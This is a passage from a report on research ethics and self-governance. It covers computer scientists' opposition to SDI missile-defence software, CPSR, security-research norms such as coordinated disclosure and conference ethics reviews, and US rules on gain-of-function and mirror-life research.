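By Parnas's account, many colleagues saw things differently. Some told him the software was impossible but the program would pay for good research. Friends wrote that any way of getting more money for their work was legitimate. Parnas also complained that all the panel's members stood to profit if the program continued, and that none had ever built battle-management software. These are one man's reports of private exchanges, and he was angry with the people he described. There was a real financial incentive,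 though, because the SDI office hoped to spend $33 billion over six years.

Danny Cohen, who wrote the acknowledgments in the panel's report, defended the other side in an essay published beside one by Parnas in *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (1987). Someone who believes that a defense could save lives may feel just as strong a duty to work on it. Professional codes don't settle the matter. Thomsen (2018) notes in a teaching case, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, that most codes in science and engineering expect members to protect public welfare and to speak up where their knowledge helps. The codes also expect members to stay within their competence, which McCarthy thought the critics had failed to do.

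Parnas's version of the duty gave scientists a reason to oppose a weapon only if it would not work. A researcher who expected a harmful system to work would need another argument, like those Wiener and Weizenbaum had made.

### The pledge to refuse SDI money

A larger group of scientists did object to the purpose of the program. In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university researchers and quickly received about 3,000 inquiries. Physics Today reported that two opponents, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, responded by starting to circulate a petition among faculty in mid-June. Parnas resigned about two weeks later, so his resignation cannot have started the movement.

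The version of the pledge that spread nationally came from faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that a reliable defense of the population was not technically feasible and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race. They also warned that the government might classify successful research, and that well-known universities would lend the program respectability merely by taking part.

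By 1986, 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed the pledge, along with 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. Support was strongest in physics. Majorities in 59 physics departments had signed by May 1986, according to Physics Today. Nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 of the country's leading physics departments signed. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by October 1985, as had 25 of the 42 mathematicians (*Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*).

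The organizers also approached computer science departments but do not seem to have published a comparable figure for them. Some computer scientists certainly refused. At Berkeley, an assistant professor named Clark Thompson circulated a separate statement, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise". Eight people signed it, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, two of the field's leading theorists, but so few signatures from one department are little evidence of what computer scientists as a whole thought.

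Signing was also easier for some people than for others. A theoretical physicist who had never needed SDI money gave up nothing by refusing it. Computer scientists depended more on the military, whose research agency, DARPA, had helped to launch their field, as Jacky points out in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. The pledge covered only SDI funds, so signers could still take other military money, but they might have worried about offending the department that provided both.

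The pledge also drew an objection based on academic freedom. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues over what research they did or whose money they took, though he had deep doubts about the SDI himself. Academics already judge each other's work for publication and promotion. If they also judged whether a colleague's cause was just, he argued, they would damage the university.

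His concern was reasonable, especially for junior researchers whose senior colleagues had all signed. But the same objection applies to nearly any norm of research responsibility, and the pledge imposed no penalty. Its supporters also cared about academic freedom, which they thought secrecy rules threatened more than a petition did.

The boycott had a public purpose beyond refusing money. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* observes that scientists could have refused SDI funding quietly. By signing publicly, they made a statement to Congress and the public, and readers could not easily tell whether it was a technical judgment or a political opinion from people who happened to be scientists.

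The pledge did not stop the research. Those who disagreed with it could still apply for SDI funding, and many universities did. The University of Texas alone held almost $26 million in SDI contracts.

### Why physicists agreed more

In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton compared how physicists and computer professionals discussed the SDI. She found that physicists described it in terms of simple systems that had to obey natural laws, which gave them some agreement and a way to speak with authority. Computer professionals described complex systems and how people produce them. They remained divided between theory and practice and never settled their dispute to the same degree.

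A calculation in the panel's report shows the advantage physicists had. The panel assumed that an orbiting weapon could reach about 2,000 kilometers, and a circle of that radius covers about 2.5% of the earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of the orbiting weapons could reach them as they rose. Supporters and opponents of the program can check this with the same geometry, without trusting each other's experience.

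Parnas had no such formula for the number of errors in an unwritten program, so he had to rely on what had happened in earlier projects and on his own judgment. McCarthy looked for a principle of computer science that made the task impossible, found none, and concluded that the critics were claiming authority they did not have. Both could be right by their own standards, which is probably why neither persuaded the other. Peter Karp, who supported the critics, replied to McCarthy on the bulletin board. He accepted that the answer required subjective judgment, but thought experienced computer professionals were among the best people to give it.

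In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton adds that computer experts appealed to common sense to make their case persuasive. Most people had seen a computer fail and could understand why a much larger one might not work the first time. This could win over the public, but it gave the profession less of an agreed position to defend.

When computer experts opposed missile defenses in the late 1960s, officials easily dismissed them as pessimists. By the 1980s their field was older and had more prestige, and the Pentagon put more of them on its panels (Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*). Parnas's resignation put the software problem on the front page of The New York Times, partly because the Pentagon had chosen him as an expert.

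Slayton's account explains differences in technical agreement better than differences in willingness to refuse money. Physicists also had a longer history with nuclear weapons, and more of them may have seen the SDI as their responsibility.

### Effects on missile defense

The essays influenced the discussion inside the program. According to Horning, the panel accepted Parnas's assessment that existing methods could not produce the software as first proposed. Seitz and another member told Horning they would not be satisfied with a recommendation that failed to address the critics. Minutes from August 1985 described the critics as an unpaid "red team", a group whose job is to find weaknesses. After receiving the panel's report, the SDI office agreed that managing the battle might be the hardest part of the project.

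In its funding legislation for 1986, Congress also ordered a study of whether the SDI was feasible, and an accompanying report required the study to cover the software. Parnas probably contributed to this, but he was not alone. Jacky had explained the software problem in The Atlantic before the resignation, and Herbert Lin of MIT had raised it in another magazine at about the same time.

Parnas and Seitz both advised the resulting study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988). It found a significant probability that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first use in a real war. The agency defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, and explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that failure was likely, a stronger claim than the agency's.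 SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

By then the SDI office planned to deploy defenses in phases, starting with a system that might stop anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of a Soviet attack. The office said it had never aimed for a leakproof shield. Its plans were much closer to what the panel had considered possible than to what Reagan seemed to have promised, though weapons costs and Soviet countermeasures also pushed them in that direction.

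The United States never built the system Reagan described. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993 and moved the remaining work to a new agency that concentrated on shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which had more to do with the program's end than any argument about software. The critics' clearest achievement was getting officials to treat software as a central problem, but they did not win computer scientists any power to stop the work.

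### CPSR and the profession

The episode did not lead to a rule for computer scientists, such as a requirement that advisers disclose their financial interests or publish their doubts about a public project. ACM printed the essays but remained reluctant to take political positions. Mathematicians went further. Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, reports that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions, and that 57% supported one refusing to lend the SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy". The vote committed the society to a public position, though it did not bind individual mathematicians.

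In computing, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) did most of this work. It began in 1981, before Reagan announced the SDI, as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Its founders included Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The members worried that computer errors might start a nuclear war. They incorporated the group in 1983 and set up local chapters.

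CPSR used its members' technical knowledge to inform the public. Its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared a paper on unreliable computers for a symposium on nuclear war in October 1983. In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer professional, sued the secretary of defense with CPSR's advice and endorsement. He argued that a policy of launching missiles on a computer's warning unconstitutionally took away Congress's power to declare war, but the courts dismissed the case. In the fall of 1985 CPSR's newsletter covered a debate at MIT in which four prominent computer scientists argued over the SDI software. CPSR later gave Parnas its first Norbert Wiener Award, according to C2 Wiki's *Professional Responsibility*.

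As the Cold War ended, CPSR turned to privacy and civil liberties, and campaigned against the Clipper chip. In 1994 Marc Rotenberg, who had run its Washington office, helped found the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which took over much of this work. CPSR continued to hold conferences and support projects, but newer organizations with paid lawyers and lobbyists had become better known.

CPSR depended on volunteers throughout its history. It could publicize a problem or support someone who spoke out, but it had no control over grants, jobs or publication, so professors could ignore it without losing anything. Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts over his own stand, and was surprised in 1987 to find that he had not. His resignation, like those of some AI company employees in 2026, left the employer free to continue with other people.

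CPSR dissolved in 2013. Reagan's program, which had brought it many of its early arguments, had ended two decades before.

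## Research ethics in computer security

Computer security, where researchers look for weaknesses in software and networks, came closer to enforceable rules than any other part of computing. A careless security experiment can harm thousands of people within hours, as a Cornell graduate student's did in 1988.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year student in computer science, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. An appeals court later said his aim was to show how weak network security was. The worm destroyed no files, but it copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly, far faster than Morris had expected, until many became too slow to use. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. The usual estimate is that the worm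 reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though nobody could count them reliably.

Cornell's commission of inquiry found that Morris had broken the computer science department's computer-use rules. It compared releasing the worm to driving a golf cart through a neighborhood's houses on a rainy day. Even a driver who broke no china, the commission said, should have known that the owners would have to clean up the mud. Cornell suspended Morris, who later finished his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT.

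In January 1990 a federal jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The appeals court disagreed in 1991, holding that they only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorization. Researchers therefore could not rely on harmless intentions as a defense.

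The Internet Activities Board, a committee that guided the internet's technical development, responded in January 1989 with a memo, *Ethics and the Internet*. In the memo, which carried no penalty of its own, the board condemned deliberate break-ins, disruption, waste of resources, damage to data and invasions of privacy. It also called negligence in experiments across the internet unacceptable, and negligence described Morris's conduct better than deliberate disruption did.

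Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an emergency response center, known as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks and collect reports of security flaws.

### Deadlines for software makers

None of this covered what researchers should do when they found a flaw legally, for example by studying a product they owned. The eventual answer, developed over years of conflict, was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher privately warns the software maker and allows time for a repair before publishing.

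At first CERT reported flaws to the software makers and kept the flaws secret until a fix was ready. Researchers complained that some companies took many months or did nothing, since customers who had never heard of a flaw did not demand a fix. In 1993 some researchers began publishing full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, whether or not the maker had fixed them. This embarrassed companies into acting, but it also informed criminals before users could protect themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, criticized the practice as "information anarchy".

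Some companies responded to security research with legal threats. In April 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in the music industry's copy protection after receiving a letter that warned of possible legal action. They sued for the right to publish, and presented the paper that August at a conference run by USENIX, a computing association that had joined their lawsuit.

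The compromise was to give software makers a deadline. CERT announced in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if the maker had not fixed it. Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard.

Suppose a graduate student finds a flaw in a home router and follows the rules Project Zero adopted in 2021. The student sends the details privately to the manufacturer, which has 90 days to release a repair. If the repair comes out on day 60, the student waits 30 days for owners to install it and then publishes. If there is no repair by day 90, the student publishes anyway, though the manufacturer may get two more weeks if the repair is nearly ready. If criminals are already using the flaw, the manufacturer gets only seven days, because owners need to know they are in danger.

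Researchers extend the timetable when a flaw is unusually hard to fix. Google's team reported the processor flaws called Meltdown and Spectre to chip makers in June 2017, and the public did not learn of them until January 2018. By then, chip makers, operating system developers and cloud providers had all been working on defenses.

Both sides accepted the arrangement because companies gained time to fix flaws, and researchers could still publish and take the credit with less risk of a lawsuit. The deadline gave companies a reason to use that time. Many companies promised not to sue people who followed their disclosure policies, and some paid for reports, as Google began doing in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the law that Morris had broken.

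In 2010, Microsoft proposed the term "coordinated disclosure" to replace "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Academics mostly kept the older term, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025).

### The Menlo Report

Disclosure deadlines did not help researchers who studied criminals' networks. A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, described taking control of one for ten days and recording the passwords and bank details it was stealing. The work revealed a great deal about online crime, but the victims had not agreed to let the researchers collect their passwords.

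That year network researchers began to debate whether infiltrating botnets was acceptable. The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded much of their work, brought some of them together with legal experts to write guidelines, published in 2012 as the Menlo Report.

The group started from the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out principles for medical and behavioral research after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The Menlo Report kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth:

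- *Respect for persons.* Researchers should obtain informed consent and protect people who are especially vulnerable.
- *Beneficence.* They should weigh the likely harms and benefits, reduce the harms, and keep personal information confidential.
- *Justice.* They should share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- *Respect for law and public interest.* They should obey the law and be open and accountable about their work.

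The group had to adapt the principles because medical researchers normally know who their patients are and can ask each for consent, while an internet experiment can affect millions of computers in seconds, and the researcher may have no way to identify their owners. The group therefore extended the principles to people whom a study could harm even if they were not its subjects. A team investigating a botnet could not ask every owner for permission, but it could collect as little data as possible, secure the data it kept, check which laws applied and look for a way to warn the victims.

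The Menlo Report was advice that nobody had the job of enforcing, and no large regulatory change followed it. For *Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures* (2021), Shilton, Finn and DuPont interviewed 12 of the report's 15 main authors, some of whom regretted the lack of money for long-term education and training.

Even the leading security conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four highest-ranked conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). No call mentioned the report until 2022. The Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived without naming a replacement.

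### The Encore study

Conferences had power over researchers that the Menlo group lacked, because researchers needed to publish in them. In 2015, SIGCOMM, ACM's main networking conference, had to consider the ethics of a paper by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster.

Burnett and Feamster's system, Encore, measured internet censorship around the world. The owner of an ordinary website added a few lines of code to a page. When someone visited, the code made their browser try to load material from a site that a government might be blocking, then reported whether it had succeeded. The visitor noticed nothing. They collected measurements from about 88,000 internet addresses in 170 countries without having to recruit volunteers.

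Critics feared that a repressive government might see the request and punish a visitor who had never chosen to make it. Burnett and Feamster replied that browsers constantly load material from other sites without asking. They also argued that seeking consent could increase the danger, because a visitor who had agreed to take part could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. They later limited their tests to popular sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which browsers contact routinely.

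The ethics review boards at the researchers' universities had declined to treat the work as research on human subjects. The program committee, which chooses the conference's papers, accepted the paper but printed a statement above it. In it, the committee endorsed neither the method nor the experiments, and said future guidelines should forbid exposing users to an appreciable risk of serious harm without their informed consent.

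The committee used the statement to tell other researchers where it thought the limit should be. The statement caused Burnett and Feamster some embarrassment, but their paper was still published. Hantke and colleagues interviewed one senior researcher who thought that such notices did not set a good example. They themselves warn that a notice may suggest that interesting enough results can excuse unethical methods. But if the committee had rejected the paper, other teams might have repeated the experiment without knowing about the objections.

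### The experiment on Linux maintainers

In August 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip harmful code into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone may propose a change to Linux, and experienced programmers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Using false names, the researchers proposed a few small changes that would have introduced security flaws. Once a maintainer responded, the researchers pointed out the flaw so that the code would not enter Linux.

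The maintainers had not agreed to take part. Reviewers for the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy advised the researchers to consult their university's ethics review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The symposium accepted the paper.

The maintainers enforced a rule of their own in April 2021, after another Minnesota researcher sent in faulty changes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took the changes for more of the same experiment and banned contributions from the entire university. The computer science department suspended the research almost immediately, and within days the researchers apologized and withdrew their paper. Volunteers then had to recheck more than 400 earlier contributions from Minnesota, most of which turned out to be sound.

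The Minnesota researchers were investigating a real danger, and warning every maintainer would have spoiled the test. But companies that hire people to test their security solve the same problem by having a few managers approve the test without telling the rest of the staff. The researchers could have sought similar approval from the leaders of the Linux project.

The ban worked because the university's researchers needed access to Linux and could not get it anywhere else. It also punished colleagues who had nothing to do with the experiment. The review board and the conference could both have objected earlier and in a more targeted way.

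### Ethics committees and mandatory statements

USENIX Security was the first of the four leading conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers. Shilton, Finn and DuPont date this to 2012, while Hantke and colleagues date it to 2013. The other three conferences had followed by 2017. After the Linux dispute, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS later did the same.

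These committees normally examine only papers that a reviewer has flagged. One or two members read the paper, question the authors through the conference's website and recommend a decision to the program chairs, who can reject it. A technically minded reviewer may miss an ethical problem, and then the committee never sees the paper. The research is also already finished by the time the committee reviews it. One conference offered earlier advice on ethics but dropped the service because few researchers used it.

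For its 2025 conference, USENIX began requiring authors to discuss ethics even if they thought the subject did not apply to their work. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of the papers in its first submission cycle, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. Over the whole year, the chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 papers for breaking submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second, according to their official message, quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025).

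Those figures show that a leading conference can quickly make authors comply with a formal requirement. They include every kind of rule violation, so they do not measure how many studies the reviewers considered unethical. By their 2026 editions, the conferences had adopted somewhat different rules. The IEEE rules below come from the 2027 call for papers, which keeps the ethics committee from 2026.

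| Conference | Who must discuss ethics | Who examines concerns | When authors must report a flaw to its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | All authors, in a separate appendix | Ethics committee | On discovery, unless they can justify a delay |
| IEEE Symposium 2027 | All authors, though they may answer "None" | Ethics committee | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, except in unusual cases |
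| ACM CCS 2026 | Authors of papers with potential ethical concerns | Chairs of each subject area | Follows USENIX's policy |

USENIX expects authors to list everyone the research might affect, describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, and explain why they went ahead. They cannot justify their work just by citing an earlier study that used the same method, and they cannot cause a harm they foresaw and then advise others to avoid it. USENIX also tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes to abandon the research or leave it unpublished.

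The Linux case made it hard for the conferences to treat a review board's approval as sufficient. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* now describes this approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

Researchers had mixed reactions to the mandatory ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers, and more than half said that writing an ethics section helped them think about their work. But a former program chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the automatic rejections. Two junior researchers described copying phrases from other papers or having an AI model write the section. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so minimal compliance may be more common than these answers suggest.

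Rejection matters more to researchers than the wording of a statement. Security researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, as many machine-learning researchers did after ICLR rejected theirs. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Two other interviewees thought that publishing in a lesser venue had "basically no impact" on a career, so the four conferences could impose a serious penalty if they all applied the same standard.

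### What security papers reported in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues studied how researchers wrote about ethics just before the USENIX requirement began. They read all 1,154 papers from the 2024 editions of the four conferences and interviewed 24 security researchers.

Of the papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Most of those presented theories, proofs, system designs or methods of detecting flaws, and did not report a particular flaw or study people, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The other 315 discussed ethics, 270 of them in a separate section. Of the 116 papers on studies involving people, 102 discussed ethics.

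Disclosure was the most established practice. The team counted 257 papers that mentioned reporting flaws, compared with 159 that discussed balancing or reducing risks in light of the benefits. Only 36 mentioned the Menlo Report by name, although 251 contained reasoning that matched at least one of its principles.

Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four conferences for ethics keywords and found almost none until the late 2000s, but found them in 22.3% of papers from 2024. Sri Ramulu and colleagues, who read the papers instead, found a share of 27% for the same year. The keyword search probably gave a lower figure because it misses discussions that use unexpected words. Part of the rise may come from growth in research on users, where ethics statements were already common.

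Published papers reveal little about projects that researchers changed or never started, but one senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that some questionable studies from 15 years earlier would be impossible today. The disclosure figures are firmer evidence because the authors reported flaws outside the paper, and companies can confirm those reports. Coordinated disclosure comes closer to a strong norm than any other practice in computing research. It protects people outside the study while there is still time to prevent harm, and conferences can reject papers whose authors ignore it.

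### Harm from a line of research

Security norms work best when a researcher can identify the people at risk and do something specific to protect them. A team that finds a flaw in a product can warn its maker, one that tests a live website can limit the load on its servers, and one that studies stolen data can remove the victims' names.

The long-term effects of a whole line of research are harder to govern, though the conferences do address misuse. USENIX requires authors to consider how publication might affect people in the future, and advises them to think about harmful uses when they choose a project. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects anyone who develops a new tool to discuss in detail whether and how others could use it for harm. As written, both policies go further than federal human-subjects review, which excludes such effects.

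Reviewers must rely largely on the authors' own forecast. They can ask a company whether it received a warning about a flaw, but nobody can confirm what attackers will do with a general method in ten years. Reviewers also judge one paper at a time, after the work is complete. Most tools in this field also have a legitimate defensive use.

USENIX gives the example of faster methods for finding flaws in software, which help both the people who repair programs and those who attack them. A team could develop such a method on its own computers, report every flaw it found and describe both uses in its ethics appendix. Reviewers would have little reason to reject the paper, or later papers that each made the method a little faster. Attackers could eventually benefit more than defenders without any team having broken a rule, and no committee would have been responsible for deciding whether the line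 of work should continue.

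## Dangerous pathogen research and mirror life

Computer security has no body that decides whether a whole line of research should continue. Biologists have argued over such decisions since 2011, when two laboratories made bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The flu researchers voluntarily paused their work for a year, but the dispute continued after they resumed. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for a broad class of experiments, and the main American society of microbiologists objected. Biologists agreed more easily about "mirror" organisms. In 2024, scientists who had hoped to build one warned that nobody should, when the ability to do so was still at least a decade away.

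### Gain-of-function research

Much research on infectious disease is dual-use. Vaccine designers need to know how a germ infects people and avoids their immune systems, and someone planning an attack could use the same knowledge.

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism an ability it did not have before. Most are harmless, such as those that alter a bacterium to make insulin. The controversial ones make a germ more harmful, help it spread or let it infect new species. Scientists run these experiments to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

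The two sides disagree enormously about the chance of such an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work on flu had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. Multiplying by the likely death toll gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose laboratory did such work, replied that they had ignored his staff's precautions. He calculated that a pandemic would start this way less than once in 33 billion years. Nobody can check either figure against experience, so a committee weighing risks against benefits has little evidence to use.

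### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately produced versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH helped fund both studies. The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

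US officials referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts created after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board could only advise, like the committee that reviewed cryptography papers in the 1980s. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to publish the general findings but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily. They defended the research as important for public health but said governments and the public needed time to discuss it.

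Meanwhile, the board's compromise proved hard to carry out. Health officials in countries with bird flu wanted the details so that they could recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a workable way to share the details with them alone. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, most of them flu researchers, favored full publication. In March the board examined revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that outcome. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export license before he sent his final version to *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

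The moratorium lasted about a year instead of 60 days. The researchers ended it in January 2013, and a month later the US government released two documents with new policies for work on certain germs and toxins, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA had ended with a conference statement that NIH immediately made binding. The flu researchers decided for themselves when to resume, and they had never agreed that the experiments were too dangerous to do.

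### US funding rules, 2014–2025

In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. These lapses weakened the argument that good laboratories could contain any pathogen. That October the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function experiments, the first of several changes to the rules.

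| Rule | Who decides | Work covered | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | The White House set the terms; agencies could grant exemptions | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals | No new federal money; a request to stop work already under way |
| Review framework, December 2017 | NIH referred proposals to a panel in its parent department, then made the decision | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced germ that could cause a pandemic | Refusal of a grant, or conditions on it |
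| Oversight policy, May 2024 | Researchers and universities identified the work; the funder decided, after departmental review of the riskiest proposals | Certain experiments on a wide range of germs and toxins, and work that could make a germ capable of causing a pandemic | Loss of current grants and possibly future ones |
| Executive order, May 2025 | The president set the terms; agencies and grantees identified the projects | Work that could seriously harm society by making an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous | An end to funding in "countries of concern" and places with weak oversight; suspension elsewhere; up to five years without federal life-science grants |
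| Funding policy, July 2026 | Researchers and universities assess the work; a single federal body advises; the funder decides | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven results and seriously harm society | No federal money for work that meets the definition; for violations, loss of grants and up to five years' ineligibility |

NIH halted 21 projects at the start of the 2014 pause but later let 10 of them resume. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the new framework added a layer of review, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

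The review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, Reason (2025) reported. There may have been few dangerous proposals, or researchers may have avoided writing them. But the panel could judge only what funders sent it, and the 2024 policy still let funders such as NIH decide which experiments needed tougher scrutiny. Erwin Chargaff had objected to the same conflict of interest in the 1970s.

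The 2024 policy had broad support among scientists. Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the research it evaluated, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in *The New York Times*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who has often defended virus research, welcomed it with reservations.

This agreement did not last. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order calling for a replacement within 120 days. In the meantime, NIH had to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in some foreign countries and suspend it everywhere else. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told *Science* that the order's vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. The replacement came more than ten months late.

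### The rules in force in late 2026

On July 20, 2026, the White House approved the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), which replaced the 2024 policy and the older rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The government will no longer fund work that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society.

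Suppose a professor wants a grant to study drug resistance in tuberculosis. Before applying, the professor must state in writing whether the work could have one of the seven results. If it could, the professor and a university committee of at least five experts draft an initial comparison of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the professor and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to avoid a prohibited result. The federal body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation before the agency decides. If the bacteria later appear to have become dangerous in one of the listed ways, the professor must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

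A professor who answers "no" avoids this review, but the federal body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. A researcher or university can lose federal grants over a false answer. The policy also makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so violations could expose a university to a fraud suit.

Unlike ethics review boards for human subjects, the new committees must consider the long-range effects of research, including possible harm from publishing information. But the policy has two large gaps. It does not forbid privately funded work, although universities with federal life-science money must report such work each year. It also leaves out purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. A computer scientist could therefore build and release such software without the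 review that a biologist would need before making one of the agents it designs.

The review system may not yet be working. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay on hold until agencies issue detailed guidance and the federal body is set up, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance was due by November 17 and the body by October 18. NIH does not appear to have announced either by early December, so the 2025 suspension probably still applies.

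Surprisingly, about half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to drugs, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules. In the same report, Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, says the government wanted to frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought agencies might apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society, ASM (2026), warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

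Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of germs, so researchers knew exactly which ones were covered, but the rules missed dangerous work on anything unlisted. The new policy covers any biological agent, so researchers have to guess how officials will judge the risk.

The policy is strong by this report's standard because it can stop researchers who disagree with it before they begin. It is much weaker as self-governance. Biologists largely wrote the 1976 rules themselves, but officials wrote these after biologists had failed for fourteen years to agree on rules of their own. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until October 19 to respond to a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards and replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

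### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution cannot reverse all these molecules in existing life at once.

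In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, argued that immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules and might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics and natural predators would probably also fail against it. It could still find food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

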